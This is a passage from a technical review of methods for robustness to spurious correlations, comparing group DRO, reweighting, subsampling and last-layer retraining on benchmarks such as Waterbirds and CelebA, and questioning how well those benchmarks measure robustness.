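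The simulations are closer to the real datasets. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them from minority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models instead did better when the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature was sufficiently noisy relative to the core feature.

### Why upweighting fades and subsampling doesn't

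One might expect a heavy enough weight on the minority examples to overcome this bias. In the linear model it can't. For an example that the model classifies correctly with a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. To equalize the groups in Waterbirds, each waterbird on land needs about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1. Early in training, when margins are small, a shift of 4.1 matters a lot. But once the model separates the training data, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all its weights. The margins then grow without limit, and 4.1 becomes negligible beside them. With or without upweighting, the model approaches the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin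 is as large as possible for the size of its weights.

A strong penalty prevents this by stopping the weights from growing. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$, worst-group error fell for large upweighted models on both image datasets and in the simulations, while ERM's stayed high. On CelebA, however, regularization didn't fully remove the effect of size, and the best upweighted model was still a small one.

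Subsampling works differently because it changes which examples the classifier has to fit. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to 56 images leaves 224, and the background is misleading for half of them. A classifier that used the background would have to memorize those 112 images, so using the bird requires less memorization. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained with upweighting, which was also the narrowest. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%, although the subsample contained only 3.4% of the training data.

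Group DRO changes its weights during training, so the argument about fixed weights doesn't cover it directly. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to methods whose weights vary, provided the weights settle at positive values. The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the group weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label, so all methods that reach zero loss from the same starting point end with the same parameters.

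For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the same holds approximately. They also proved that if a penalized network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus an error that vanishes as width grows. A mild penalty therefore barely changes the predictions. In a small test with six digit images, ERM, upweighting and group DRO ended with the same parameters under a penalty of 0.1 and with different ones under a penalty of 10.

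These results assume unlimited training time and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. They also don't cover unregularized networks with a classification loss, because the approximation breaks down when the weights grow without limit. Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds in that setting, so the gap doesn't contradict the theorems. It does suggest that a finite training run on a real network can end far from the theoretical limit.

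Changing the loss, like adding regularization, can keep importance weights effective. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of their failure all used losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. If the loss instead falls as $m^{-\alpha}$, where $m$ is the margin, multiplying it by a weight $w$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, which matters however large the margins become.

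Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, studied linear classifiers that fit all the training data but with a larger margin on minority examples. Increasing that margin lowered the worst-group error, up to a point, but raised the average error. Adding a weight penalty changed their error bounds only by constant factors, although a stronger penalty helped the worst group in simulations. At least in linear models, a classifier can fit every example and still do well on rare groups if it is trained to have the right margins.

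### Later evidence on memorization and regularization

The 2020 explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, though the paper acknowledges that this need not be true. The assumption seems doubtful for Waterbirds, where the species determines the label and the hard part is recognizing the species. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) proves a similar result for a spurious feature that is merely easier to learn. If the inputs contain no details specific to individual examples, ERM learns the spurious feature first, then shifts to the core feature to fit the examples that the spurious one gets wrong. If there are many such details, ERM uses them to memorize those examples instead, and the classifier follows the spurious feature on new data.

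You, Dai and colleagues (2025) give some direct evidence of memorization in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and switched off the one to three channels with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the minority groups but by at most 2.2 on the majority groups, and test accuracy stayed fairly stable. One would expect this if a few channels stored individual minority images. But the network classified only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land correctly in training, so it was far from having memorized either group, and the experiment is weaker evidence about networks that fit all their training data.

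Other work questions how much the max-margin bias explains. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses linear networks and finds that shortcut features correspond to the directions that training fits fastest. These features also contribute more to the output after convergence, and they can dominate the decision even when the margin is controlled, so the max-margin bias is not the only cause. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also rejects a margin-based explanation for why retraining only a network's last layer on held-out data works so well.

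Regularization can also increase reliance on a spurious feature, as the ERM results on Waterbirds suggest. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for linear regression under ERM. They replace the object in an image with an unrelated one, keep the background, and measure how much the model's output still varies with the original label. With enough data and no penalty, the expected value of this measure is zero. It rises as the penalty increases, and under their conditions the penalty that gives the best ordinary test loss lies in the range where it is rising. Very large penalties bring it back to zero, but only by shrinking all the outputs, which wouldn't help a classifier that uses only the output's sign.

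Bombari and Mondelli also show that a very large random-features model, even without a penalty, makes nearly the same predictions as a penalized linear regression. In their setting, increasing the model's size has a similar effect to regularizing it, whereas the two had opposite effects in the upweighted models of 2020. The findings are compatible because a penalty helps the rare groups only when the objective gives them enough weight.

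A penalty can also target the spurious feature directly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a model in which worst-group error rises as the classifier aligns with the spurious direction and falls as it aligns with the core direction. It therefore penalizes the network's internal representation instead of the overall size of its weights.

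The finding that larger models do worse doesn't hold in general. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models of different sizes on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, without early stopping. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, as long as the classes were balanced appropriately during training. Pretraining may be part of the reason. In the theory of Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point but not on how the examples are weighted, so a better starting point can improve the model even when reweighting has no effect.

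## Comparisons with simpler methods and other benchmarks

Group DRO adjusts its group weights throughout training, whereas upweighting fixes them in advance. There would be little reason to use group DRO if this simpler method did as well. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, along with ERM, using a version of upweighting that samples every group equally often. They tuned all three methods over several penalty strengths and stopped each run at its best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

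| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves almost nine-tenths of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO's remaining lead is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO was also tuned over eight settings and upweighting over three, because only group DRO can use the adjustment for group size. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

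### When fixed weights can match group DRO

For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always has the group DRO solution among its minimizers. The proof treats group DRO as a game in which one player chooses the parameters to lower the loss and an opponent chooses the group weights to raise it. If the loss is continuous and convex and the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded, the game has an equilibrium $(\theta^*, q^*)$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The parameters $\theta^*$ solve the group DRO problem, and because the first player can't improve on them, they also minimize the loss with the weights held at $q^*$:

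$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{g=1}^{m} q^*_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

These weights needn't be equal across groups. Suppose two groups have losses $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. Group DRO chooses $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses are about 0.44. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same $\theta$, but equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, where the first group's loss is 0.64. In general, finding the right weights requires solving the group DRO problem first.

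For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter, in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0. This can happen if a compromise value of the parameter gives both points a loss of 0.6, while each of two extreme values gives one point a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. Whatever the weights, the extreme value with zero loss on the more heavily weighted point has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so it beats the compromise. This cannot happen with a convex loss, because the midpoint between the two extremes would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points.

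Neural networks have non-convex losses, so group DRO can in principle find solutions that no fixed weighting would produce. The example doesn't show that this happens on real data. MultiNLI might be such a case, but Sagawa and colleagues tried only one set of weights on it.

### The same tuning for every method

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tuned the simpler methods much more thoroughly. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy. They also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender or religion. The table gives average worst-group test accuracies in percent.

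| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| JTT | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Upweighting by class | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling by class | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Upweighting by group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

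On Waterbirds, group DRO scores only 1.6 points higher than ERM, and its score varied by 3.4 points between runs. The best result comes from subsampling, which uses 224 of the 4,795 training images. Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the differences are statistically significant only on MultiNLI. JTT, which trains a second network with extra copies of the examples the first one misclassified, does no better than ERM on Waterbirds when ERM is tuned the same way.

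ERM's 85.5% is 21.8 points above the figure in the original comparison, although both teams fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and selected models in the same way. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images and tried three penalties, each with its own learning rate. Idrissi and colleagues got their best ERM result with batches of 4 images, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.001. Sagawa and colleagues tried that learning rate only with a penalty of 0.1. Idrissi and colleagues report that results depended most on the learning rate, but they didn't test which of these differences raised ERM's score.

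Their group DRO result may also understate how well the method performs. They did not tune the adjustment for group size, which added about six points on Waterbirds in the original experiments.

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that group DRO performs so well on MultiNLI because the spurious correlation there is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Equalizing the group sizes is then a drastic correction. Subsampling, for example, would keep only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can make a smaller correction because its weights depend on the groups' losses rather than their sizes.

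When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM. Group labels in the validation data therefore matter a great deal, even for methods that ignore them in training. When they considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, the same average fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12.0 for group upweighting, but only 1.5 for subsampling. This fits the theory that the effect of upweighting fades over long training while that of subsampling doesn't. The best group DRO setting on Waterbirds had a penalty of 1.0 and stopped after about six passes through the training data, so this second team also found that group DRO needs strong regularization.

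With early stopping, upweighting by group also resembles subsampling. Each batch has as many minority as majority examples, so the minority examples soon repeat while many majority examples haven't appeared yet. Idrissi and colleagues calculate that their best upweighted model on CelebA had used only 44% of the majority examples when training stopped.

### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods except ERM and JTT train the whole network with the groups or classes in mind. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is unnecessary because ordinary training already produces good features for recognizing the bird. They trained ResNet-50s with ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested the networks on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds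 against plain grey.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Without a misleading background, all three networks recognize birds about equally well, including the one trained without minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A network can therefore represent the bird well and still misclassify the image, because its last layer gives the background too much weight.

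Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the ERM network and replaces only its last layer. It takes a random subset of the validation images with equal numbers from each group, runs them through the network, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting features. It repeats this with ten subsets and averages the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

Worst-group accuracy for DFR and group DRO, respectively, was 92.9% and 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.3% and 88.9% on CelebA, 74.7% and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and 70.1% and 69.9% on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier papers. DFR is about level with group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points lower. It needs no group labels on the training set.

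Last-layer retraining does need group labels on the validation set, which it uses as training data. This gives it an unusually large advantage on Waterbirds, because the balanced validation set contains over a hundred waterbirds on land, around twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on images the network had already trained on worked significantly worse.

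Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, offer one reason why the last layer favours the background. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the network's features along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The usual penalty on large weights is then proportional to

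$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

so relying on a high-variance direction costs little. If the background produces more variation in the features than the bird does, the penalty favours the background. Whitening rescales the features so that every $\lambda_k$ is 1. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a refitted last layer on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, with no group labels in the fitting, and it also improved DFR there. It made no significant difference to either on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may even be useful for the task.

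DFR can only reweight features that the last layer receives. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that they couldn't recover the core feature well in an artificial dataset where that feature was a photograph of a car or truck and a simple digit always matched the label.

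Another problem is that a single feature can respond to both the object and the spurious attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions in training. Some neurons that were kept by DFR responded to the lesion when no patch was present, but switched to the patch when there was one. The evidence comes from heatmaps of a few neurons, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps can be inaccurate.

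Le and colleagues report a 21.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy, but by the usual definition the gain was 13.3 points. Their figure is the improvement for malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group under ERM, whose accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group.

### What a Waterbirds score shows

The same method can get quite different scores on Waterbirds in different papers. These are worst-group accuracies in percent, leaving out results that a paper copied from an earlier one:

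| Source | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 91.4 | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | – | 92.9 |
| Le and colleagues | 72.9 | – | 91.3 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9 | 82.2 | 90.7 |

Group DRO's lead over ERM ranges from 1.6 to 27.7 points. A new method could therefore beat a published ERM score mostly because of tuning. DFR's results vary much less, at least in these three papers.

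Even a fair comparison on Waterbirds might not carry over to other datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 methods. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the second-lowest on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass:

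- **ERM failure.** An ERM model should do much better on some groups than on others. The standard deviation of its accuracy across groups is 12.7 points on Waterbirds, but only 0.7 on a benchmark called ImageNetBG.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. Their standard deviation is 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.2 on ImageNetBG.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty.

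For the last test, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model with ERM and another with rare groups upweighted, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst group's test images $X$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{upweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging use of the spurious attribute helps a lot. If a benchmark is valid, its agreement with other benchmarks should weaken as the difference in $K$ grows. Bell and colleagues measure how steeply the agreement falls, and a higher value is better.

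Waterbirds passes all three tests. It scores 0.41 on the last, tied for highest with Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. Part of the agreement may therefore come from comparing the dataset with a near-duplicate. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that spurious correlation isn't the main difficulty in NICO++. This makes DFR's reversal less surprising, but the reversal still shows that a high Waterbirds score is a poor guide to performance on tasks that are hard for other reasons.

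MultiNLI, where group DRO has its largest lead, passes the first two tests and fails the third, with a value of −0.04. The lead is real, since two teams found it independently, but if Bell and colleagues are right, it is weak evidence of how well group DRO handles spurious correlations in general. Their verdict is itself weakened because the test compares MultiNLI mostly with image benchmarks, and they computed $K$ with BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images, which they acknowledge aren't comparable.

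Bell and colleagues found that group DRO had the best average worst-group accuracy across all their benchmarks. When they excluded the invalid ones, a resampling method came first. It beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, although by less than a point on three of those six, including Waterbirds. They recommend choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own task. On six of the eight datasets where they tried this, it did better than always using group DRO.

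### Results from 2026

Group DRO is still a competitive baseline. In the Waterbirds comparison in *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026), group DRO and other methods that directly target group performance did better than the paper's own method, which doesn't use the group labels. Recent papers usually sort methods by the labels they need. Garg and colleagues, for instance, put group DRO in its own category because it uses group labels in training, and compare DFR and JTT separately because they use group labels only for validation.

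The best worst-group accuracies on the standard dataset are now a little above 90%, hardly higher than the 91.4% reported for group DRO in the original paper. More of the progress has been in using less information about the groups. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) retrains the last layer without group labels. It alters the stored features of training images until a last layer fitted to them does better on the hardest validation images.

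*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, to pre-train features that don't depend on the background. Its method slightly outperforms DFR on standard Waterbirds and stays above 90% when every training background matches the bird, a setting where DFR and group DRO both fail. A control with the same amount of data did worse on the standard dataset, so the extra images don't fully explain the result.

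Subsampling and upweighting both assume that group proportions are what matters. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, tested this assumption by training a ResNet-50 on 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images. Their selection method favours images with visual features that are still rare in the subset, as long as similar images share those features.

| Subset | Minority examples | Worst-group accuracy |
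|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' selection | 18.8% | 68.6% |
| Same group sizes, random images | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Same group sizes, easy images | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Same group sizes, difficult images | 18.8% | 52.2% |

Changing the proportions accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points between the first two rows. But choosing difficult images cancels that gain, so proportions alone don't explain robustness. The choice of images seemed to matter much less in JTT's experiments, where replacing the repeated images with random ones from the same groups lowered the score by less than a point. The two results are compatible because JTT keeps the whole training set and only repeats some images, whereas a network trained on 480 images has no other data to compensate for a poor selection.

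General-purpose multimodal models can classify Waterbirds images without training on the dataset, but their scores aren't directly comparable with those of trained classifiers. Qwen3-VL reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% in tests by Roder and Schweighofer, but it was instructed to ignore the background, which gave it the information that group DRO gets from group labels. The labelling error also lowers untrained models' scores more, because they can't learn the wrong labels from the training images.
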